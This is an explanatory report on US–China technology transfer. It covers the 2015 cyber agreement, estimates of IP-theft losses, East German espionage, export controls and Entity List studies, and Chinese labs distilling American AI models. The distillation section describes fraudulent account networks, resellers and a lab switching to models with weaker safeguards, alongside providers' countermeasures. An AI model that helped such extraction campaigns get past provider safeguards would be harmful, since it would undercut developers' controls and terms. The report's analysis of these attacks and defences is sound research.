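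In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces, or theft by employees.

Publicly reported incidents then fell sharply. The CSIS list has 12 entries for 2014, ten for 2015, four for 2016 and 11 for 2017, and CSIS concludes that the decline reversed within a year. These numbers are small, and entries are usually dated by a report or criminal charge, which can come years after the theft. A year with few entries may therefore still have had a lot of hacking.

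The decline may also have begun before the agreement. The IP Commission (2017), a private group of former officials and business leaders, noted that the volume of attacks might have fallen since about 2014. It thought the reason could be a Chinese crackdown on military hacking units, or a shift by those units from mass hacking to fewer, more discreet intrusions. According to CSIS, Xi was also trying to stop officers from stealing technology and selling it to companies for private gain.

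By 2018 the United States was again accusing China of large-scale commercial hacking. That December it and four allies blamed China for a 12-year campaign against companies in 12 countries. If they are right, the hacking continued throughout the period of the agreement. The two people charged by the Justice Department have not stood trial, so the accusation rests on the governments' evidence.

In November 2021 an American jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an intelligence officer in China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. Xu had recruited experts from American aviation companies, often by inviting them to speak at a university. The conviction contradicts Beijing's claim that the Chinese state takes no part in commercial theft, but it does not prove that the state was behind the many other thefts for Chinese companies.

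### The $600 billion estimate

The IP Commission estimated that intellectual property theft costs the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year, a range it reached by adding three separate estimates together.

| Component | Low | High | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | Assumes that 20% of $143–203 billion in fakes replaced genuine sales |
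| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1% of an $18 trillion economy |
| Trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1–3% of an $18 trillion economy |
| Total | $227 billion | $599 billion | |

Trade secrets make up about 80% of the low total and 90% of the high one. The figure of 1 to 3% of national income comes from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, the organisation that Passman led. According to *PwC and CREATe.org Launch Report* (2014), the report used studies of fraud, tax evasion, piracy and corruption as a proxy for trade-secret theft. This assumes that trade-secret theft costs a country about as much as these other kinds of wrongdoing, and the report had no direct evidence for that.

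The total also covers theft by people of every nationality, including Americans who steal from a local competitor. China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019), by the lawyer Mark Cohen, criticises how the Commission reached the total but wrongly describes all of it as the cost of Chinese theft. Some people attribute most of the loss to China by citing its 87% share of the counterfeit goods that American customs officers seized. Cohen objects that such seizures provide no information about trade secrets. In 2017 customs seized clothing, watches and shoes most often.

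People in this debate have long cited large round numbers. Cohen cited losses of $250 billion a year when he asked for a higher diplomatic rank while he was the American embassy's intellectual property attaché in Beijing from 2004 to 2008. That figure may go back to a 1993 magazine article.

Other methods give much smaller sums. In 2010 the US International Trade Commission estimated that infringement in China cost American companies $48.2 billion in sales, royalties and fees. The range was wide, from $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion, because many companies could not calculate their losses. The estimate covers only China, but it includes pirated films and fake brands, which have little to do with the gap in advanced technology.

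Ciuriak and Ptashkina's *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (2021) puts the value of trade secrets that leaked abroad from the United States in 2019 at $2.1 billion. It reaches this figure by assuming a loss of 1.62%, the share of stock that American shops lose to theft and error, on the $128.7 billion that Americans earned from foreigners for the use of intellectual property. This method also relies on a proxy, and the choice of shop losses is strange. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of at least 86, so neither is a sound basis for policy.

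Kao and Tadepalli measured losses more directly by comparing companies that had lost secrets with others in the same industry. Within five years, the victims' revenue and research spending were about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. Failed thefts had no such effect, which suggests that losing the secret caused the drop and that thieves had not just chosen companies already in decline. The evidence is weaker for research spending, where the difference between successful and failed thefts was not statistically clear.

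The study's estimates for whole industries are harder to believe. It estimates that American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60% over ten years, a very large effect for a handful of known thefts. If Chinese companies had used the stolen secrets to win the victims' customers, Chinese exports should have risen, but they fell at first and ended with no net gain. They did rise in sectors where the theft had failed. Chinese companies may have used the secrets mainly to replace American goods inside China, which would not appear in Chinese export figures. The sectors may also have differed in ways the study did not account for.

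### What East Germany gained from its spies

A study of what China gained from theft would need records kept by the thieves. Such records exist for East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept a database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists scientific and technical information from informants in the West. Because it covers thefts that nobody detected at the time, it avoids the main weakness of the American case lists.

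In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database to estimate how spying affected productivity in East German industry. Their 2017 draft describes the method. Between 1968 and 1989, nearly 3,000 informants supplied 189,725 items, and intelligence staff labelled each item with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used these keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. They then tested whether an industry that received more information over three years, relative to its output, narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three.

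Each additional item per million euros of output reduced the logarithm of the gap by 0.049. The number of items per million euros had a standard deviation of 1.4 across industries and years, so an increase of one standard deviation narrowed the gap by about 7% (0.049 × 1.4). According to ITIF (2022), the published version gives 7.3 percentage points.

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether spying only appeared to help because the intelligence service had targeted industries that were about to catch up anyway. They looked at changes that the service probably had not planned, such as productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effect of spying became larger. They also checked 18 other countries that had received none of the information and found no similar gain on West Germany.

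The overall benefit of espionage was modest. Without it, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The draft put East German productivity at about 35% of the West German level in 1989, which implies a level of roughly 30% without espionage. The draft's own estimate of the effect was only about 6% on the same measure, so the result depends heavily on the details of the method.

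Most of the information was of little use. The gains came mainly from the 2.8% of graded items that the service's own evaluators rated "very valuable". The gains were also concentrated in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the widest gap, spying had no clear effect, probably because East German engineers lacked the capacity to use what they received.

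Espionage also displaced domestic research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, the study's measure of research activity. Doing less research saved money in the short run but left East German companies dependent on stolen information, which stopped coming when the country ceased to exist in 1990.

The limits of espionage are clearest in computers and electronics. About 100,000 items concerned this sector, far more than any other, yet West German productivity in it rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage. In 1986 the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the intelligence service for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. It received material in 1988, and East Germany produced a working chip that year, but Japanese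 companies were already mass-producing such chips.

### How far the East German result applies to China

The finding about absorptive capacity suggests that China could gain more from a stolen secret than East Germany did. China has far more engineers and is technologically close to the leading companies in many fields. It can also buy foreign machines, hire foreign specialists and test a stolen process in factories that sell to demanding customers. The Soviet Union had few of these advantages, and its stolen technology often led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

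These advantages also mean that China depends less on theft. East Germany had few lawful ways to obtain Western technology, so a stolen document often had no substitute. A Chinese company may be able to license the same design or reverse-engineer it from a product on sale. Theft could also affect domestic research differently in China, because Chinese companies compete with one another and cannot all stay ahead by relying on the same stolen process. East German state enterprises did not face this competition and could send the intelligence service lists of what they wanted.

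Glitz and Meyersson think the Western trade embargo was a major reason for East Germany's spying, which increased as the controls tightened. But what East Germany stole did not make up for the trade it had lost. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that spying was more productive in industries where East Germany imported much less than West Germany.

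## Learning from published research and from rivals' AI models

An AI developer can learn a lot from its rivals without stealing their files. It can see what is possible from a rival's product and learn methods from published papers and open-weight models. If it can get an account, it can also question the rival's model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. By late 2026, American companies and officials were blaming distillation for much of China's progress in AI.

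### How an AI developer follows quickly

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning and did not publish its training method, but competitors could see from the results that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

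Published papers and open-weight models also save followers work. DeepSeek's first large language model largely followed the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, so DeepSeek did not have to test every alternative itself. But a published design usually comes without the training data. Data that teach a model to reason or use software tools are expensive because someone has to write or check worked solutions. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, provides such data cheaply.

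### What distillation can and cannot transfer

The developer first collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming tasks. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them, preferably showing its working. The developer discards poor answers, for example by running the code against tests, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. For each token (a word or part of one), training raises the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. It does so by reducing

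loss = −Σ ln p(teacher's next token | prompt and answer so far).

A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. The teacher model can also grade the student's own attempts, so that the student learns to earn higher scores.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer explained that this method appeals to developers short of computing power because an American model answers a hard question once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer many times. The American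 company's chips also generate the answer.

For its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained two versions of an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The first was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from its own attempts, and it solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The second was trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and it solved 72.6%. Copying a stronger model therefore worked much better for this model than trial and error. DeepSeek still concluded that surpassing the best existing models would take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

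An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), found narrower benefits from training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style and barely improved on tests of knowledge and programming that the copied answers did not cover. The two experiments are compatible because R1's examples covered the tested skill in detail and the student model already knew a lot of mathematics.

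Distillation does not give the student the teacher's parameters, most of its factual knowledge or the means to build the teacher's successor. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. It also provides little data compared with what a model's initial training uses. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used in the initial training of its V3 model. A developer that distils still needs the chips for initial training.

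### What American companies reported

In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House select committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models. OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from.

Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Most of the requests concerned programming, the use of software tools and reasoning.

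Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies using internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The evidence is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has not published the logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and supports export controls.

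Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger volumes. The periods differ, so the table includes a rough daily average.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
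| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused two companies of obtaining other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly set up a service reselling access to American models through a shell company.

The exchanges produced fewer new training examples than their number suggests. Most of Z.ai's requests cleaned up material it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and saved at least some of those answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help build its training systems.

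In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six companies and calling distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the amount of copying does not show how much it improved a model.

Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither of those two had been released by then. Every Claude model it lists came out after R1's first release in January 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

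The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 was offline for nearly three of the five weeks before Kimi K3's release on 16 July. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic described in September was by Z.ai. OpenAI has separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

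### Chinese replies and outside doubts

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025, when the journal *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper. The company told reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model might have been trained on AI-written text from the web. That denial does not address the 2026 traffic.

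American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side called it standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

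The ministry's claim is true of at least one company, Nvidia, which openly trained a family of reasoning models on solutions from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's licence allowed this, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but breaking those terms breaches a contract, and opening accounts with stolen payment cards is fraud. Distillation can therefore be ordinary fast following or close to theft, depending on how the developer gets the answers.

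The effect of the copying is also in doubt. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, argued in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. The R1 experiment supports him, since it used more than five times as many examples to train a model far smaller than DeepSeek's leading ones. His argument is much weaker for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and for the volumes reported in September.

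### Chinese methods and their use in America

DeepSeek's papers contain original work that could not have come from copying the answers of rivals' models. One example is multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of every earlier token that a model refers back to as it writes. In long texts, this record takes up much of a chip's fast memory. In DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, it was 93% smaller than in the company's previous large model.

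DeepSeek also improved mixture of experts, a design Google researchers had used years earlier. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek split the experts into smaller ones and had some of them process every token, so that the others could specialise. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for each token.

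A third contribution, group relative policy optimization, made reinforcement learning cheaper. Earlier methods usually needed a second model to predict how well the first would do. In DeepSeek's method, the model tries each problem several times, and each attempt's score r becomes

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight attempts are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct attempts get an advantage (A) of +1.7 and wrong ones −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The method does not require a second model. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1.

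DeepSeek then used it to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, without using any worked solutions at that stage. R1-Zero's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The base model's training data may have included AI-written text, but it is hard to attribute most of the improvement to distillation.

American developers have adopted some of this work. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trained several of its open models with DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method. Researchers in the two countries have also built on each other's methods. The American researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, a more efficient training procedure, in 2024, and a few months later Moonshot published changes that made it work for large models.

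Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies mention Chinese open models in their papers, though somewhat less often than American ones. American patents rarely mention the Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the models commercially but do not disclose this for legal and political reasons. The patent data cannot confirm this, because so few mentions could equally mean that the companies do not use the models.

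### Blocking accounts and altering answers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese developers go through resellers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It also requires some users to prove their identity and runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract training data.

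Another defence is to make answers less useful for training a rival model. Claude shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which gives that model less to learn from. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could harm legitimate customers who are wrongly suspected, and the agencies note that Chinese developers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

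Strong safeguards at one company can lead distillers to target another company's models. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Z.ai then switched to an older Claude model and a leading model from another American company because it judged their safeguards weaker.

Even so, the defences may be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next large model, GLM-5.5. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation, but did not say how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

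### The June 2026 licence requirement

For 18 days the US government also controlled access to American models directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign national. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States (Kahn (2026)), so it controlled deemed exports. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

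Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required", including for deemed exports (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

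The requirement is therefore no longer in force. Anthropic still withholds Mythos 5 from the general public. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. The diffusion rule's control on models' parameters is also gone, so the companies' own terms are now the main barrier keeping Chinese users from the best American models.

The June order was apparently prompted mainly by concern that the models could help people carry out cyberattacks, and it was not aimed specifically at distillation. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) stresses the order's effect on allies, whose companies and governments lost access without warning. It argues that these countries should hedge, partly by using open-weight models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a control meant to protect American technology could win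 customers for Chinese companies.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, estimates how long restricting an AI model delays different groups. The restriction delays only those who lack a substitute, and people can find substitutes through several channels, including theft, distillation, resellers and rival products. Each channel provides a substitute at some yearly rate, and the expected wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates. In Commey's illustrative case, sophisticated adversaries have a combined rate of 0.95 and an expected wait of 1.05 years. Ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain software, have a combined rate of 0.70 and an expected wait of 1.43 years, so the restriction delays them longer.

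Suppose that distillation contributes 0.35 to the adversaries' rate. Blocking it would reduce the rate to 0.60 and lengthen their wait to 1.67 years, longer than the defenders'. In this example, stopping distillation would make restricted access much more effective, but the adversaries would still catch up through the remaining channels.

### How much copying can explain

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design (AsiaOne). Anthropic is closer to Washington's view, arguing that people wrongly credit Chinese innovation for progress that depends in significant part on American models.

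DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Anthropic attributed only the 150,000 exchanges before that date to DeepSeek. The 12.1 million exchanges in July came too late to help that model. Distillation therefore cannot explain much of V4 Pro's ability, unless DeepSeek also copied on a large scale from other American companies, or from Anthropic without being noticed. The case against Moonshot is stronger, because its 23 million exchanges partly overlapped with the final months before it released Kimi K3.

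Kimi K3's strengths, programming and agent tasks, were also the skills that Moonshot's requests to Claude had targeted. Distillation would likely produce this pattern, but Moonshot's own training could too. Programming is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check automatically whether a program works.

The founder of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic nor the three agencies accused the company of doing so. In March 2026, its Dola-Seed-2.0 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. If its staff obeyed the ban, a Chinese company can come close to the leaders without distilling their models, at least in everyday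 conversation. But ByteDance is one of China's richest technology companies, and smaller laboratories may depend more on copying.

Distillation therefore probably saves some Chinese developers months of work on reasoning, programming and tool use, but it is unlikely to account for most of what their models can do. A better estimate would require training the same large model with and without answers from American models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures.

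If Chinese models began to fall behind after safeguards were tightened, mainly in the skills their developers had been copying, that could be some evidence that the copying had mattered. The remote access rule of November 2026 makes this harder to judge because it cuts Chinese companies' computing power at the same time. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans said the rule could push the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027, and Moonshot thinks losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more (The Business Times).

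## What trade and company data show after export controls

Trade and company records provide a cleaner test of export controls than the progress of AI models, because the US government restricted some products and companies but not similar ones. Economists who have compared the two groups mostly find that Chinese buyers lost access to American goods, but disagree about whether those buyers then invented more or less.

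### Chip and equipment sales after 2020

Bonnet and colleagues studied four rounds of American restrictions between June 2020 and November 2023. They compared restricted products with unrestricted ones, and exports to China with exports to other countries. Suppose that after a rule takes effect, Japan's sales to China of a restricted kind of machine rise by $50 million more than its sales of an unrestricted kind. If the same difference in Japan's sales to other countries is $10 million, they would attribute $10 million to a worldwide shift in demand and the remaining $40 million to the rule.

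By this method, American exports to China of the restricted kinds of chips fell by 21.6%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of 39% to no change. A second method, which weights small trade flows the same as large ones, gives a fall of 36%.

American customs records probably miss much of the effect on AI chips because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and chips shipped directly from there to China count as Taiwanese exports. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 26%, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to the close ties between Taiwanese factories and American chip designers. Singapore's rose by 37%, while those of the six other economies in the study, taken together, did not change significantly.

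By contrast, those six economies' exports to China of the restricted kinds of chipmaking equipment rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The EU's exports rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%. American exports of such equipment did not change significantly, although the US share of the Chinese market fell. Some of Singapore's increase may be sales by American equipment makers, which have factories there.

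The size of the increase depends on the method. Giving all trade flows equal weight reduces it to 23%, which suggests that the largest flows grew most. A version that allows for changes in China's demand for broad product groups gives 37%. China was paying for many new chip factories at the time, so it would probably have made some of these purchases without the controls.

Stockpiling may account for another part. The prospect of the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 gave Chinese factories a reason to buy early. Other countries' equipment exports rose by 28% after the American rule of October 2022 and by 74% after that of November 2023. Suppose a factory planned to buy ten machines a year for three years, but instead bought 20 in the first year, ten in the second and none in the third. A study that ended after the first year would show that purchases had doubled, although the three-year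 total had not changed.

The trade data end in August 2024, or earlier for some exporters, so they cannot show whether purchases later fell below normal. The increase became clear about eight months after a rule and continued until the end of the data, longer than a brief rush would last. But growth in China's total equipment imports slowed during 2024, after the imports had nearly doubled in the year to December 2023.

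Chinese firms can still use machines they bought before the export controls, which weakens the controls. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips on older lithography machines.

Bonnet and colleagues convert the changes into taxes to compare the controls with a more familiar policy. If a 1% tax cuts exports by 5%, a typical figure for manufactured goods, the 21.6% fall in American chip exports is equivalent to a 4.3% tax (21.6 / 5). The 66.2% increase in other countries' equipment exports is equivalent to a 13.2% subsidy. The tax figure understates how much the chip controls affected AI developers. A 4.3% tax would let a Chinese laboratory buy any chip at a slightly higher price, whereas the controls blocked sales of the fastest chips and left most others in the same customs category unrestricted.

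Other countries do not always make up for lost American exports. A 2024 study by Ando and colleagues, cited by Bonnet and colleagues, found that Japan's exports of high-end semiconductors to China fell significantly after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The six economies' exports to Russia fell much further, by about 93% for restricted chips and about 99% for restricted equipment. Western sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine probably explain most of that collapse, but it shows how far trade can fall when most suppliers act together.

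### How importers responded to the 2007 rule

A 2007 rule required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. The government's draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after companies commented, leaving 59.

Liu and colleagues followed Chinese importers of the restricted goods and of the dropped goods until 2013. Importers of restricted goods cut their purchases of those goods from the United States by 90% in value, and from all countries by 55%, relative to importers of dropped goods.

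The way officials chose the goods helps explain why this result seems to contradict the rise in equipment sales after 2022. One reason they dropped categories was that other countries also sold such goods, so the goods in the 59 remaining categories were probably harder to replace. Chipmaking equipment, by contrast, had well-known Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

Besides spending 49% more on research, the affected importers filed 41% more patent applications and named 30% more people as inventors on them. Patents related to the restricted goods rose by 65% and other patents by 42%, so the firms were not only trying to replace those goods. Their sales still fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group.

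The evidence for an increase in patents is stronger than the evidence for an increase in research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained clear, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also counted the applications that were later granted, because Chinese examiners should reject any that simply copy foreign technology, and found that these rose too.

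Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods had the largest percentage increase, with related patent applications rising by 361%. But they started from a very low level, and the average supplier went from about 0.02 related applications a year to 0.09. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the study, that is roughly 90 extra applications a year.

The way suppliers were identified could also exaggerate the increase in the supplier result. Liu and colleagues used tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, because earlier invoices were not available. A company that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would therefore count as a supplier, while one that failed and lost its customers would not.

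Other cut-offs have had similar effects. Liu and colleagues cite Juhász (2018), who found that French firms mechanised cotton spinning faster when a blockade cut trade during the Napoleonic Wars. They also cite Alfaro and colleagues (2025) on China's 2010 cuts to its rare earth exports, which spurred innovation in foreign industries that relied on these minerals.

### What happened to companies on the Entity List

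In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 Chinese companies from the Entity List in an international patent database. For their main estimates, they compared companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent records.

After listing, a company's patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to the comparison group. The fall was 14.0% when Cao and colleagues gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, so the average patent was also less important by this measure.

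The revised *Technological Decoupling?* (2025) attributes the decline in patenting "primarily" to companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Cao and colleagues' 2024 draft had attributed it entirely to these companies. Companies without such partners did not patent less, and by some measures they patented more. After listing, companies worked less with Americans and more with inventors in Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies.

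Listing also shrinks a company's business. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 listed companies with about 2,100 similar unlisted ones. The three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found that listing cut revenue by an average of 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, which suggests that the companies did not usually come close to bankruptcy.

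A listing restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell, so it is not obvious why revenue should fall so much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products may get worse without American components, or that customers may see a listed supplier as a risk. The loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, but the fifth-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020, when the list was much shorter.

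Albertson and colleagues had to leave out most listed companies because only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had published enough accounts, including at least three years of them after listing. Companies that failed quickly are therefore missing, which could make listing look less harmful than it was. The companies in the study had about 640 employees on average, so the results are weak evidence about much larger companies such as Huawei and SMIC.

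Chinese industry as a whole may lose less than the listed companies do. A listed company can move work to a new company that is not on the list, as Huawei reportedly did when it sold Honor. The listed company's accounts would then show a collapse in sales even though much of the business had survived. Albertson and colleagues could not measure how often this happens.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026), a summary of research first published in 2024, combines patent citations from 2000 to 2021 with the accounts of listed companies to trace the effects further along the supply chain. Profits fell at sanctioned Chinese companies and they innovated less, as did companies that build on their technology. But companies that supply technology to the sanctioned sectors became more productive and produced more original research.

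### Why the patent results conflict

| Study | Restriction | Comparison | Effect on targets | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 product categories, 2007 | Importers of 18 dropped categories | Patents up 41% | Related patents up 361% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–19 | Similar unlisted companies | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for citations | Slightly more patents in supplying fields |
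| Han and colleagues | Entity List | Companies less exposed to it | Less profit and innovation | Higher productivity, more original research |

The studies all found that innovation rose among Chinese suppliers, as critics of the controls would expect if buyers switched to domestic products. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, found direct evidence that Chinese companies that the US government targeted lost American suppliers and formed new relationships with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, but the count does not show whether the new suppliers' products were as good.

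The findings conflict on the companies that the controls hit directly, probably in part because the kind of restriction differed. An importer that lost an American component in 2007 could still work with American engineers and buy other American products, while a listed company could lose all of these at once. If losing partners damages research more than losing products does, listed companies that never had American partners should respond much like the importers of 2007, which is roughly what Cao and colleagues found.

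American companies also cut back their business with China more than the law required. Crosignani and colleagues found that after export controls targeted one of an American supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not targeted and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones. This may help explain Cao and colleagues' finding that unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields as listed ones also patented slightly less.

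The period matters because Chinese firms were further behind in 2007. Much of what they lacked already existed elsewhere, so they could look for a known solution. By 2018–21, when the United States greatly expanded the list, some listed companies were competing near the frontier, where a lost American input might have no known substitute.

But being close to the technological frontier also helped. Cao and colleagues found that listed companies lost less if they already had many patents or worked in sectors where China was close to the American level. Liu and colleagues found that importers that already had patents increased their patenting most. Both results point to absorptive capacity. A company can respond to a control with useful research if the product it can no longer buy is only slightly beyond its ability. Even an advanced company may fail if the product is as hard to make as an extreme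 ultraviolet lithography machine.

The studies also count patents differently. Cao and colleagues count only invention patents, while Liu and colleagues include utility patents, a Chinese category that is easier to obtain and generally protects smaller improvements. This difference can explain only part of the conflict, since Liu and colleagues also found an increase in granted invention patents.

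None of these explanations fully settles the matter, because studies of the Entity List also conflict with one another. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies that found more innovation, research or patenting after companies were listed. The difference between product rules and company listings cannot explain why studies of listings disagree. The studies may have matched different companies to their patent and financial data, and with only a few hundred companies listed, the choice of which to include could change the result.

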